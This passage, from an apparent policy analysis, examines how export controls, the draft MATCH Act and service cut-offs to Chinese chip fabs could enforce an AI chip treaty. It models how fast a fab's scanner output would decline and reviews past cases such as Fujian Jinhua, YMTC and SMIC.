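The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV scanner to China. In September 2023 it began to require licences for the more advanced immersion DUV scanners, and a year later it added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the United States had been controlling. Around the start of 2024 it also partly revoked a licence it had already granted for shipments of two scanner models to China. A treaty penalty would depend on this power to revoke licences, because a fab in good standing would be receiving its supplies under valid ones.

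Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The requirement applies to most destinations and does not name China. Japanese law also controls the transfer of technical knowledge, so the government can restrict some of the work Tokyo Electron's engineers do for customers.

European law is weaker on servicing. The EU's export-control regulation requires permission for technical assistance mainly when it supports weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Dutch rules also cover software and technology for the listed machines, but a local engineer who brings no controlled part or document may not need a licence to service them. A treaty that relied on the Netherlands to stop servicing would probably need a new Dutch rule that covers the work itself.

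ASML can therefore still maintain most of the scanners it has sold in China, as long as it has licences for the parts and software that need them. Press reports say its work must not improve a scanner's throughput, or its overlay (how accurately one layer lines up with another), by more than 1 percent. On a scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour, this would allow fewer than three extra wafers an hour. The licence terms are not public, so it is unclear what baseline the limit uses. If the baseline is the scanner's original specification, ASML can fully restore a worn machine, but if it is the machine's condition when the engineer arrives, an ordinary repair could break the limit.

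### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, that would deal with servicing directly. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes it as an attempt to write chip-tool controls into statute, so that the Commerce Department could no longer decide them alone. ChinaTalk considers the servicing clause the critical part.

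The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House by Representative Michael Baumgartner on April 2, 2026, mainly restricts supplies to "covered facilities". These include any fab in China or another "country of concern" that makes advanced chips, except existing fabs that belong to companies based elsewhere. They also include facilities linked to five Chinese companies, which are SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. A facility is covered if one of these companies has ever owned it, or if it manufactures at that company's direction. Chinese toolmakers and their partners are covered too.

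Servicing a covered facility would require a licence, and the agencies would have to follow a policy of refusing it. The definition of servicing includes nearly everything a field service engineer does, in person or remotely: installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training, and passing on good maintenance practice. A supplier that withdrew its engineers would therefore also be stopped from coaching the fab's staff by video.

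The bill gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. American agencies would have to list the equipment and facilities within 60 days and start negotiating at once. By day 150 they would either certify that every allied supplier country had acted or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy Departments agreed and an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps. With the extension, a fab could have 240 days' warning, about as long as an older laser in a busy scanner runs between major services. The bill acknowledges the risk that Chinese companies would use the extra time to stockpile equipment.

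If an ally did not act, the United States would extend its own jurisdiction. It could claim control over that country's tools and components directly, or restrict the use of American components inside them. The 25 percent allowance for American content would fall to zero. The ban on exports to covered facilities applies to any item that US law can reach, not only machines, so it could extend to Japanese photoresist made with American technology. Proving this would be harder for a chemical than for a scanner that contains an American chip. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners.

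The law would expire after five years, and ChinaTalk argues that no president could reverse the controls alone before then. This would be a serious problem for a treaty penalty, because suppliers must be able to return once the fab complies. The bill lets agencies lift the extended controls when an ally adopts its own controls, but it has no provision for a Chinese fab that changes its behaviour. An American president who promised to restore servicing might need Congress to act first.

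### How the bill has changed

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which Senator Pete Ricketts introduced on April 13, would still deny servicing licences but treats each ally separately. Before extending US jurisdiction over a country's exports, the agencies would have to certify that diplomacy with that country had failed and that further delay would materially harm US security. So if Japan agreed and the Netherlands refused, only Dutch exports would face the extended controls. Under the Senate text's more precise test, China can already replace a tool only if Chinese makers can meet 75 percent of demand from all the countries of concern, with a tool that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to buy. The bill has no expiry date.

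Later in April, Baumgartner offered a softer version in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Servicing would still need a licence, but the operative clause no longer requires agencies to refuse one. A reporting clause does require them to review servicing applications "under the same standard". That could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or only that American and allied officials should use the same test. Allies would get 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension.

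In other respects the substitute is more practical for stopping supplies. Under it, agencies would assess particular components, such as ultraviolet light sources, optics, and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place. It also suggests using General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars anyone from servicing an item they know was exported illegally. BIS would write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties for breaking them.

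The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner offered to the annual defence bill in June, keeps most of this. It adds consultation with allies when agencies choose the equipment and fabs, and lets the Commerce Secretary grant the waiver without the agreement of three other departments. Agencies could also keep their certifications and reports confidential, which might help an ally cooperate quietly.

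| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | House substitute, April | House defence amendment, June | Reported deal, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, with policy of denial | Licence, with policy of denial | Licence, review standard unclear | Licence, review standard unclear | US permission needed; no outright ban |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days | 150 days |
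| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Judging allies | All together | Country by country | All together | All together | Not reported |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years | Five years | Not reported |

By July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version of the MATCH Act, and senators planned to put it into their own defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Semafor reported White House opposition in August. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described this as the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add the MATCH Act to the defence package, and also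 reported the softer servicing rule. As of December 4 the final package had not been published or passed, so these terms could change.

The softer rule would suit a treaty better than the original. If officials can grant or refuse each servicing licence, they can withhold service from a fab that overproduces and restore it later. A fixed policy of refusal gives the fab nothing to gain by complying.

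### Can ASML switch off a scanner remotely?

All these laws leave the fab's machines running until something wears out. A remote shutdown would be much faster. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV scanners in Taiwan if China invaded. They said American officials had raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

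The report is credible evidence that officials discussed the idea and that ASML offered some assurance. No public document or demonstration confirms how a shutdown would work. It could use a special command, an expiring software key, or the removal of a program that the scanner needs to start. The method matters because a fab could block a command by disconnecting the scanner from outside networks, but disconnecting would not help if the machine needed regular approval from ASML to keep working. It is also unknown whether ASML could switch the scanner back on without damage or long recalibration.

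Bloomberg's report was about EUV scanners, so it does not show that ASML can disable the DUV scanners in Chinese fabs. ASML's remote diagnostic service does not show this either, because permission to read a machine's sensors need not include permission to stop it. A treaty could require new scanners to have a tested shutdown function, controlled by keys that several countries hold jointly. Fabs would want strong assurances before accepting this, since a stolen key or a false finding of a violation could stop lawful production worth billions of dollars.

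### What happens to a supplier that keeps supplying

The case against Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, shows how the United States punishes a supplier. In Massachusetts, the company built ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into wafers to change their electrical properties, and sent them to its South Korean unit for assembly. From there they went to SMIC in 2021 and 2022 without the necessary licences, after SMIC had been added to the Entity List. In February 2026 Applied Materials and the Korean unit agreed to pay about $252 million, which was twice the shipments' value of roughly $126 million and the most the law allowed.

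US law sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of under $400,000, whichever is larger. For a large machine, this can deter. Suppose a supplier earns a profit of m on each dollar of a sale worth V, and the authorities catch it with probability p. If it keeps its profit but pays a fine of 2V when caught, the sale does not pay when

p × 2V > m × V, or p > m / 2

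With a 40 percent profit margin, a chance of detection above 20 percent is enough to deter a supplier. But the fine depends on the price of the item supplied, and a cheap part can be worth far more to the fab than it costs. A $20,000 seal may keep a scanner running when a stoppage would cost the fab millions a day, so the fab could pay a small dealer many times the fine.

BIS has stronger penalties for such cases. It can bar a company from receiving anything covered by US export law, and courts can imprison people for up to 20 years for wilfully breaking the rules. A bar would be devastating for ASML because its subsidiary Cymer makes scanner lasers in California. But the penalty would be hard to use, because stopping ASML's production would also hurt every fab in the world that follows the rules.

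The Applied Materials settlement came more than three years after the last shipments and did not stop SMIC from using the machines. It may still deter other suppliers, especially public companies with a lot to lose. A treaty would need customs officers and inspectors who could intercept prohibited supplies before they reached the fab, with fines as a backup.

### From a violation to a cut-off

The process would start with a treaty body finding that a particular fab had exceeded its quota. The finding would need to identify the fab, the period, and the size of the excess with its margin of error, because supplier governments would have to turn it into specific legal orders. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, a case could reach the Executive Council within about a week, but either founding member could then block the finding. A cut-off would follow reliably only if the accused state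 lost its vote or a technical body had the authority to make the finding itself.

The treaty body would then instruct governments to stop the supplies, because it has no power over ASML or Tokyo Electron. Governments have acted at different speeds. The American rule of October 2022 took effect within days of publication. Japan took almost four months from announcing its equipment controls to enforcing them, and the Netherlands took almost six. In the earlier example of a fab that gains $100 million a month, a four-month delay adds $400 million to the gain. At the same odds of detection and punishment, the loss needed to deter the fab rises by $1.6 billion.

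Letters to individual companies are much quicker. In May 2025 BIS wrote to the main suppliers of chip-design software to tell them that sales to China now needed licences. It withdrew the restrictions in early July, after about five weeks, as part of a trade truce. Design software is easier to withhold than a network of engineers and parts stores, but the episode shows that a government can impose and lift a cut-off within weeks. Treaty members could prepare such letters in advance, leaving only the fab's name and the date blank. The letters would need to allow emergency work on toxic gases and other hazards, and state what the fab must do before supplies resume.

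Export law doesn't cover deliveries within a country. If an American fab exceeded its AI chip limit, the Dutch government could refuse an export licence for ASML's parts, but Applied Materials could still deliver parts from an American warehouse. The United States would need a domestic law that let it stop these deliveries. Without one, the penalty would hurt countries that import their tools much more than those that make them, and China would have good reason to reject the treaty as unfair.

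The number of governments that must act together depends on the item. The Netherlands alone could stop new modules from ASML, Germany could stop Zeiss optics, and Japan could stop most advanced photoresist. For DUV lasers, the United States would have to restrain Cymer while Japan restrained Gigaphoton, or the fab might switch suppliers. A treaty body could begin with items that depend on a single government, but sending all the stop orders on the same day would be safer, because advance notice to one supplier would let the fab rush through purchases from the rest.

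Suppliers would also have to stop releasing parts from their local warehouses, because those parts have already crossed the border. US law covers transfers within a foreign country, but a new Dutch export rule might not apply to parts already in Shanghai. The order should therefore cover parts that suppliers hold abroad, parts in transit, and broken modules waiting for repair.

A penalised fab could still get supplies from other fabs. The MATCH Act exempts many existing foreign-owned fabs in China, which would keep receiving parts for similar machines. A chipmaker with several fabs could also move parts or half-finished wafers between them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that a bridge carried wafers between two neighbouring SMIC buildings in Shanghai, only one of which was under the tighter US restrictions. Inspectors would therefore need to treat connected buildings as one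 fab and count the parts that the chipmaker's other fabs receive.

Laser modules are relatively easy to count because their use follows a scanner's pulses. Suppose a lawful fab has 20 scanners, each firing 4 billion pulses a month, and its laser chambers last 40 billion pulses. It should need

20 × 4 billion / 40 billion = 2 chambers a month

If the fab orders three, it accumulates 12 extra chambers a year, enough to supply ten busy scanners elsewhere for that year. The supplier could require the fab to return each worn chamber, with its serial number and pulse count, before sending a replacement. Photoresist is harder to trace, because a fab can claim it spilled or discarded a bottle it actually passed on. Inspectors could compare the fab's photoresist purchases with the number of wafers it exposes, but they would need access to production records at fabs that nobody has accused of a violation.

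## How quickly output falls after a cut-off

After a supplier withdraws, each scanner keeps running until something breaks that the fab cannot fix. The speed of decline therefore depends on how often such failures happen, how many spares the fab holds, and how much it can salvage from stopped machines. Nobody has published reliable figures for all three, but a simple model with assumed figures can still show how the decline would unfold and what would have to be true for each published prediction to be correct.

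### Availability with and without the supplier

A scanner's availability depends on two averages:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, and MTTR is the mean time to repair, including the wait for a diagnosis and a part. Suppose a scanner runs for 500 hours between failures and takes 25 hours to repair. Its availability is 500/525, or about 95 percent, which is normal for a DUV scanner. If repairs take 100 hours without the supplier's specialists, availability falls to 83 percent. If missed maintenance also halves the time between failures, it falls to 71 percent, about the level of the worst EUV scanners in 2019.

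Repairs would probably take longer even where the fab has good engineers. @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the trade, writes in *Lithography War* that immersion scanners generate machine data that the fabs running them cannot see. Without that data, local staff would have to find some faults by trial and error.

A missing part reduces output more than a slow diagnosis does, because the scanner cannot run until the fab gets a replacement. A fab without parts therefore loses scanners one by one, rather than losing some of every scanner's time as it does when it loses expertise.

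### A model fleet of 20 scanners

The model below covers only lost parts. All its inputs are assumptions, not measurements from a real fab:

- The fab has 20 identical scanners, and its output is proportional to the number running.
- Each scanner needs, on average, one part a year that only the supplier can provide, and these failures come at random.
- The fab has 10 spares in stock, and any spare can fix any failure.
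- Nothing more arrives after the cut-off, from the supplier or anyone else.

Twenty scanners use 20 parts a year, so the stock lasts six months. After that, every failure stops a scanner for good. The number still running t years after the cut-off is

N(t) = 20 × e^(−(t − 0.5)) for t > 0.5

This leaves about 12 of the 20 scanners working after one year and four to five after two. Output falls more slowly than the number of working scanners because all 20 run for the first six months. The fab still makes about 89 percent of its normal output in the first year and about 38 percent in the second. The reported loss after one year would therefore be 40 percent if measured by working scanners but 11 percent if measured by that year's wafers.

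Cannibalising dead scanners for parts slows the decline a lot. If each dead scanner supplies parts for two repairs, the fab loses only one scanner for every three failures, so the fleet shrinks a third as fast. About 17 scanners still run after one year and 12 after two. Output is 96 percent of normal in the first year and 72 percent in the second.

The next table varies the stock and the failure rate. "Salvage" means that each dead scanner supplies two repairs.

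| Spares in stock | Parts each scanner needs a year | Stock lasts | Output in year 1 | Output in year 2 | Year 1 with salvage | Year 2 with salvage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No time | 63% | 23% | 85% | 61% |
| 10 | 1 | 6 months | 89% | 38% | 96% | 72% |
| 20 | 1 | 12 months | 100% | 63% | 100% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 12 months | 100% | 79% | 100% | 92% |
| 10 | 2 | 3 months | 64% | 10% | 84% | 44% |

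Extra spares only delay the decline in output, while a higher failure rate makes it start sooner and fall more steeply. A treaty body would therefore most want to know the failure rate, which is known to suppliers but not to outsiders.

### Where the model is too kind or too harsh

Real spares are not interchangeable. Suppose the ten spares are one each of ten different parts, all equally likely to fail. The first four failures would take about ten weeks, and there is an even chance that two of them would need the same part. Some scanners would therefore probably stop while most of the spares were still unused.

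Random failure also poorly describes parts that wear out on schedule, such as laser chambers. Suppose instead that every chamber lasts exactly a year, that their ages are evenly spread, and that the fab has ten spare chambers. The spares go to the first ten scanners that need them, which then stop between months 12 and 18. The other ten scanners stop during the second half of the first year. First-year output is about 88 percent, much as before, but second-year output is only about 13 percent. Salvaging parts from stopped scanners doesn't help, because their chambers are worn out. The fab's best options would be to run chambers past their service interval or fire the lasers less often.

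However, a fab may be able to take parts from machines at other fabs. @lithos_graphein puts the number of immersion scanners operating in China at about 350. Many were bought recently. McGuire testified that Chinese buyers took 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. If the whole country lost its supplies and the government wanted to protect one AI chip fab with 20 scanners, it would have to strip about ten other scanners a year for parts, or 3 percent of the national fleet. This could continue for several years, but not indefinitely, because the remaining fabs would need parts too.

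### Accuracy can slip before a machine stops

A scanner can keep exposing wafers at full speed while the share of working chips falls, because small shifts in alignment, focus or temperature build up between services. Multipatterning has little tolerance for these shifts.

Losses from drift compound across layers. If drift spoils an extra 1 percent of chips at each of the dozen or so critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip, and the losses are independent, 0.99^12, or 89 percent, of the chips survive. That 11 percent loss reduces output by as much as the loss of scanners does in the model's first year. At 3 percent a layer, the fab loses 31 percent of its good chips even if every machine keeps running. These rates are invented, and engineers could limit drift by recalibrating more often, though this would take up scanner time.

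Industry observers expect the loss of servicing to do slow damage, but the two cited here don't give a rate. The research firm TrendForce thinks that losing the original suppliers' maintenance could hurt efficiency, yield and capacity use over the long term. The Next Web, a technology news site, expects a servicing ban to degrade capacity over time because yield depends on regular maintenance.

The need for precise alignment also limits salvage. Asia Times quotes a Guangdong columnist, who writes as Chengwa, warning that the tiniest misalignment in an immersion scanner can set off a chain of errors, and that nobody should remove a wafer stage without factory calibration. The columnist was explaining why the machines are hard to copy, but a technician moving a stage from a dead scanner to a live one would face the same difficulty. If only pumps, circuit boards and valves can be moved easily,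 two repairs per dead scanner may be too optimistic.

### The scarcest item sets the total

Every wafer has to pass through every type of tool, so a fab can make no more than its tightest step allows:

good chips = (capacity of the scarcest tool or material) × (share of chips that work)

Suppose a fab has enough working scanners for 60 percent of normal output, enough etching chambers for 90 percent, and enough photoresist for 30 percent. The photoresist shortage limits it to processing 30 percent, so repairing scanners wouldn't increase output until the fab got more resist. If the share of chips that work had also dropped by a quarter, the fab would produce 22 to 23 percent of its normal number of good chips.

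The effect of a cut-off on output is hard to predict from a single item. Fabs usually plan around their scanners, which cost the most, and keep some slack in cheaper tools. Losing a tenth of the etching chambers might therefore not reduce output at first. Withholding ten items instead of one makes it much more likely that the fab runs short of something it cannot replace, though it does not do ten times the damage.

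### EUV scanners, DUV scanners and materials

EUV scanners would probably fail much sooner than DUV scanners. This example again assumes a fleet of 20, with ten spare droplet generators and nothing else in short supply. If each generator lasts 1,000 hours, the figure for 2019, the spares run out in three weeks and only about four scanners are running after three months. If generators now last 3,000 hours, which is a guess, the spares last nine weeks, and about eight scanners are running after six months and two after a year. Collectors would also lose reflectivity in the meantime. There is no public estimate of how fast an EUV fleet would decline to compare with these figures.

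A cut-off of materials, by contrast, takes effect only when stocks run out. A fab with three months of photoresist works normally for three months, and then cannot print the layers that need it. If its AI chips use a quarter of the resist, the fab can keep making them for a year by giving up its other products. But resist has a short shelf life, which roughly limits how long any stockpile can help. Sealed laser modules have no such limit, and a determined fab could store several years' worth.

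There is little published discussion of materials. ChinaTalk comes closest, noting that tools constantly need new parts because gases run out or something breaks, but it does not estimate how long a fab's gases would last. At DUV fabs, a shortage of photoresist may well reduce output before a shortage of scanner parts does, but this depends on the size of the fab's stocks, which fabs keep secret, and on whether it can qualify another brand.

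### Testing the published predictions

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicts in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that ending maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's immersion DUV fleet within a year. It bases this on one unnamed semiconductor expert, who told CNAS that ASML's tools need maintenance by the company about every six months.

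Service intervals are based on when ASML prefers to work on a scanner, so they can't be used to predict when an unserviced scanner will fail. If every scanner stopped at its first missed visit, and visits were evenly spread, half the fleet would be down in three months and all of it in six, which is far worse than CNAS predicts. If scanners usually keep working after several missed visits, a year without service might make little difference. The model's 12 working scanners out of 20 would fit CNAS's prediction, and 17 out of 20 arguably would too, since CNAS doesn't quantify "significantly".

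The American Enterprise Institute also gives an interval of about six months, but its endnote for the figure cites only the CNAS article, so both think tanks are relying on the same anonymous expert.

McGuire says China likely could not keep operating its DUV scanners without ASML, but gives no time frame. Later in the same testimony, McGuire makes a milder prediction, that servicing restrictions would likely degrade China's advanced production capability. After three years in the model, fewer than two scanners are still running if fabs cannot salvage parts, and about nine if they can. The stronger statement therefore depends on fabs being unable to salvage or copy parts, which McGuire does not discuss.

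The boldest claim, which ChinaTalk attributes to "some experts", is that all the tools would be inoperable within a year. The model fleet would shrink below one scanner in that time only if each scanner needed about 3.5 parts a year that only the supplier can provide, or about 9.5 if the fab could salvage enough parts for two repairs from every dead machine. Older lasers could account for part of that demand. In a busy fab, a laser that needs service every 30 billion pulses needs it about 1.6 times a year, whereas a new 80-billion-pulse chamber needs replacing only about 0.6 times. A fab with old scanners, few spares and no machines to strip for parts could conceivably lose nearly all its scanners in a year, but the claim looks too strong as a forecast for every fab in China.

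ChinaTalk also doubts that the fabs would halt abruptly, because the local engineers who service the tools would find new employers. Its author is less sure about parts, and writes that nobody understands what would happen if the fabs lost them. The model also produces a gradual decline, but this isn't independent support, because the decline follows from assuming random failures and a stock of spares.

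Similar warnings date back to at least 2024. That August, van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts when they expired at the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the advanced DUV tools might become inoperable the following year. ASML continued to service them, so the prediction was never tested.

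ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, takes the opposite view. At an event in November 2026, he said that machines would not necessarily stop if ASML withdrew, and that somebody else would immediately start servicing them under another brand, according to *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha (王, 2026). He gave no figures. ASML knows its machines' failure rates better than anyone, but it also earns money from this servicing and opposes the ban.

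### Does the penalty arrive in time?

A cut-off can only reduce what a fab makes afterwards, and a DUV fab could still make a great many chips. Chips that have already left the fab can go on training and running AI models for several years.

The model gives a simple measure of this. If supplies never return, the fab's total remaining output, in years of normal production, is

s + 1/λ

where s is how long the spares last and λ is the number of supplier-only parts each scanner needs a year. For the basic DUV fleet this comes to 0.5 + 1, or 18 months of full production. With salvage it is 42 months. For the EUV fleet it is only about two months if droplet generators last 1,000 hours, and six if they last 3,000.

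Eighteen months of production could yield millions of AI chips. Twenty scanners would produce about 2.6 million working chips in the first year after a cut-off and 1.1 million in the second, if each scanner reached half of its theoretical 2.4 million exposures a year, each wafer needed 100 exposures and held 60 large chips, and one chip in five worked. For comparison, Huawei's target for all of 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, the bare chips that go into its AI processors.

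A fab that also makes other products can sustain AI chip output for even longer, because it can reassign its surviving scanners to AI chips. If AI chips normally occupy six of the 20 scanners, the basic fleet can keep making them at the full rate for about 20 months, or about four years with salvage. The fab can also process nearly finished wafers first and start fewer new ones, which keeps deliveries up for a few months. During this time, the cut-off would mostly hurt customers for the fab's lawful chips.

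The delay also weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, the fab's output was worth $400 million a month, and cheating was profitable unless the fab expected to lose more than $4 billion. Without discounting, a fab with the basic DUV fleet would lose that much about 26 months after the cut-off, and one with the salvage fleet after a little over three years. With an EUV fleet that uses 1,000-hour droplet generators, it would take about a year. These figures assume that the fab stops overproducing as soon as it loses its supplies. If it continues, it gains more from cheating, so the loss needed to deter it is larger.

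In practice the fab would not have to wait that long, because supplies resume once it complies. It could overproduce, run on its spare parts for six months, and then comply. Under the model's assumptions, it would use up ten spare parts and lose no output.

For a fab that depends on DUV scanners, the penalty would probably cut output too late to stop the extra chips from being made and used. It looks much faster against a fab that depends on EUV, and it might be fast against either kind if the fab could not replace its photoresist. A treaty could shorten the delay by limiting how many spares a fab may hold. With no spares, the basic fleet's output falls to 63 percent of normal in the first year instead of 89 percent, but a fab that obeyed the AI chip limits would then lose production whenever a delivery was late.

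## What happened to fabs that lost service or materials

No fab that makes advanced chips in large numbers has ever lost all its foreign suppliers at once, so there is no direct test of the previous section's model. Four partial cases come closest. Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker, lost nearly all its foreign support in 2018. YMTC and SMIC were established producers when they lost American servicing in 2022, and both kept most of their Dutch and Japanese support. In 2019, South Korean chipmakers had to wait for licences for three Japanese materials.

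| | Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | YMTC, 2022 | SMIC's advanced lines, 2022 | South Korean chipmakers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was withheld | Foreign tools, parts, engineers and process development | American tools, parts and engineers | American tools, parts and engineers | Three Japanese materials, until each licence came through |
| What continued | Chinese tools, some chemicals | Most Dutch and Japanese support | Most Dutch and Japanese support | All tools and servicing, nearly all photoresist |
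| Maturity | Pilot line | Established | Established | Established, world leaders in memory |
| What else changed | Criminal charges, loss of its technology partner | Loss of a major customer, memory slump | Weak demand in 2023, then heavy investment | Memory slump, state aid for local suppliers |
| Result | Line expected to stop within five months | Production and development continued | Output grew | No reported loss of production |

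### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua was founded in February 2016 with state money to make DRAM, the working memory in computers. In November 2018, Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* reported that Jinhua's plant had cost about $6 billion and was months away from full production. The company had around 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, compared with the 60,000 it planned. Its manufacturing process came from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that had sent about 300 engineers to work on the project.

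The United States put Jinhua on the Entity List on October 30, 2018. *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (US Department of Commerce, 2018) required suppliers to get a licence for every item covered by US export law, and officials would deny applications by default. The department argued that Jinhua's new capacity probably relied on American technology and threatened the American firms that supply memory for military systems. The Justice Department also charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American memory maker.

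Applied Materials' staff left the same day. KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers too, and ASML pulled out within days, abandoning its work on a second production line. ASML left even though the order came from the US government, not the Dutch one, probably because its scanners contain American lasers and other parts. UMC suspended its development work on October 31. Jinhua still received machines from the Chinese toolmaker Naura and truckloads of ammonia and other chemicals, and its managers looked for equipment in Japan and South Korea.

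These substitutes were not enough. Clarke's *UMC backs away from China DRAM venture* reported that UMC was moving about 140 of its engineers off the project. By early 2019 more than 200 had gone home, and Jinhua was expected to stop production by March because it was running out of imported materials, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. bit-tech's *Fujian Jinhau reportedly at 'the end of the road'* gave a similar account. Both articles relied on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, so they amount to a single forecast, and the exact date of the halt is uncertain.

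A halt in March would have come four to five months after the listing. This is much faster than the decline of the model DUV fleet, but the two are hard to compare because Jinhua ran out of materials, and there is no sign that its scanners had worn out. Jinhua's low output also made its materials last longer. A stock that would have lasted ten days at the planned 60,000 wafers a month would have lasted four months at 5,000.

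Jinhua was also new, which matters even more. A new fab needs suppliers' engineers to install its tools and adjust hundreds of process steps until the chips work, whereas an established fab has already done this and needs help mainly to keep the process stable. Jinhua had one product and no commercial sales to pay for a long search for substitutes. It could not switch its scanners to a simpler chip that it already knew how to make, and it had few machines to strip for parts. It also lost UMC, the partner that was developing its product, and might have failed without UMC's engineers even with full servicing and plenty of photoresist.

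Jinhua's collapse shows that toolmakers from two countries can leave a fab within days when the legal risk is high enough. It is little help in predicting how long fabs penalized by a treaty body would last, because those fabs would already be making AI chips in quantity.

Jinhua survived as a company, but the cut-off seems to have delayed it by years. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, Micron settled with Jinhua in December 2023, and a US federal judge acquitted Jinhua of the criminal charges in February 2024. In late 2024, the trade press named it among the Chinese firms selling DDR4, an older type of memory, at steep discounts. No reliable public figures exist for its output, so it is unclear how close it has come to its original plan.

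### YMTC and SMIC after October 2022

The US rule of October 2022 on servicing advanced Chinese fabs affected companies that already had working products. Han and Ke reported in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA began withdrawing staff from Chinese fabs on October 12. S&P Global reported that KLA stopped servicing Chinese lines that made advanced chips. Citing the South China Morning Post, S&P Global also reported that Lam removed its American engineers from China and told its US employees not to serve customers there.

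YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that KLA and Lam were withdrawing dozens of support staff from YMTC and pausing upgrades to its tools. According to TrendForce (2022), YMTC also let several key employees who were US citizens resign to avoid violating the rule.

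Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that YMTC had spent the weeks before the cutoff trying to buy all the American equipment and spare parts it could, though nobody confirmed how much it got. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* cited a person familiar with the matter who expected some lines to keep running on stockpiled components.

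Benzinga reported that ASML told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it assessed the rules. ASML's other engineers could still serve them, as could Japanese engineers from Tokyo Electron, and Japanese companies could still sell them photoresist. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated the cut-off when it wrote that ASML's employees could no longer help YMTC.

But losing American support is serious for a flash memory maker. Modern flash chips stack memory cells in hundreds of layers, and the fab must etch billions of deep, narrow holes through the stack. Etching and deposition, in which Lam is especially strong, are therefore more critical than lithography. The South China Morning Post later reported that YMTC was urgently seeking Chinese replacements for important parts of its Lam machines. So YMTC needed parts that it could no longer get from Lam, although no public source gives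 the number of machines that stopped.

YMTC nevertheless kept improving its chips. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a retail drive in 2023 and one with about 270 working layers in early 2025. YMTC had developed the 232-layer design before the withdrawal, so the 2025 chip is stronger evidence that it could still develop new technology. Neither finding shows how many chips the fab scrapped or what its chips cost to make.

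Output and employment are harder to interpret. TechPowerUp reported that YMTC was laying off a tenth of its workforce because it had lost business from major American customers, including a deal to supply Apple. Memory prices were also falling worldwide. If YMTC made fewer wafers in early 2023, the cause may have been fewer buyers rather than fewer working machines. YMTC does not publish the figures needed to tell which.

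SMIC's published output figures cover the whole company, but the 2022 rule applied only to its advanced lines, and most of its production uses older technology. SMIC's total capacity grew from about 714,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022 to 1,096,500 in mid-2026, when it was using 93.7 percent of that capacity, according to SMIC (2026). (SMIC counts each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 of the 8-inch ones.) Shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 60 percent higher than in the first quarter of 2024.

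This growth came mostly from new machines. SMIC planned to spend about $7.5 billion in 2025, and its management said that 82 to 85 percent of such spending goes on equipment, according to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Minutes)* (2025). Total capacity can grow even while older machines decline. If a company's existing machines lost 5 percent of their capacity in a year and new machines added 15 percent, the total would still rise by 10 percent. SMIC's figures also count wafers, not working chips, so a fall in yield would not reduce its reported utilisation.

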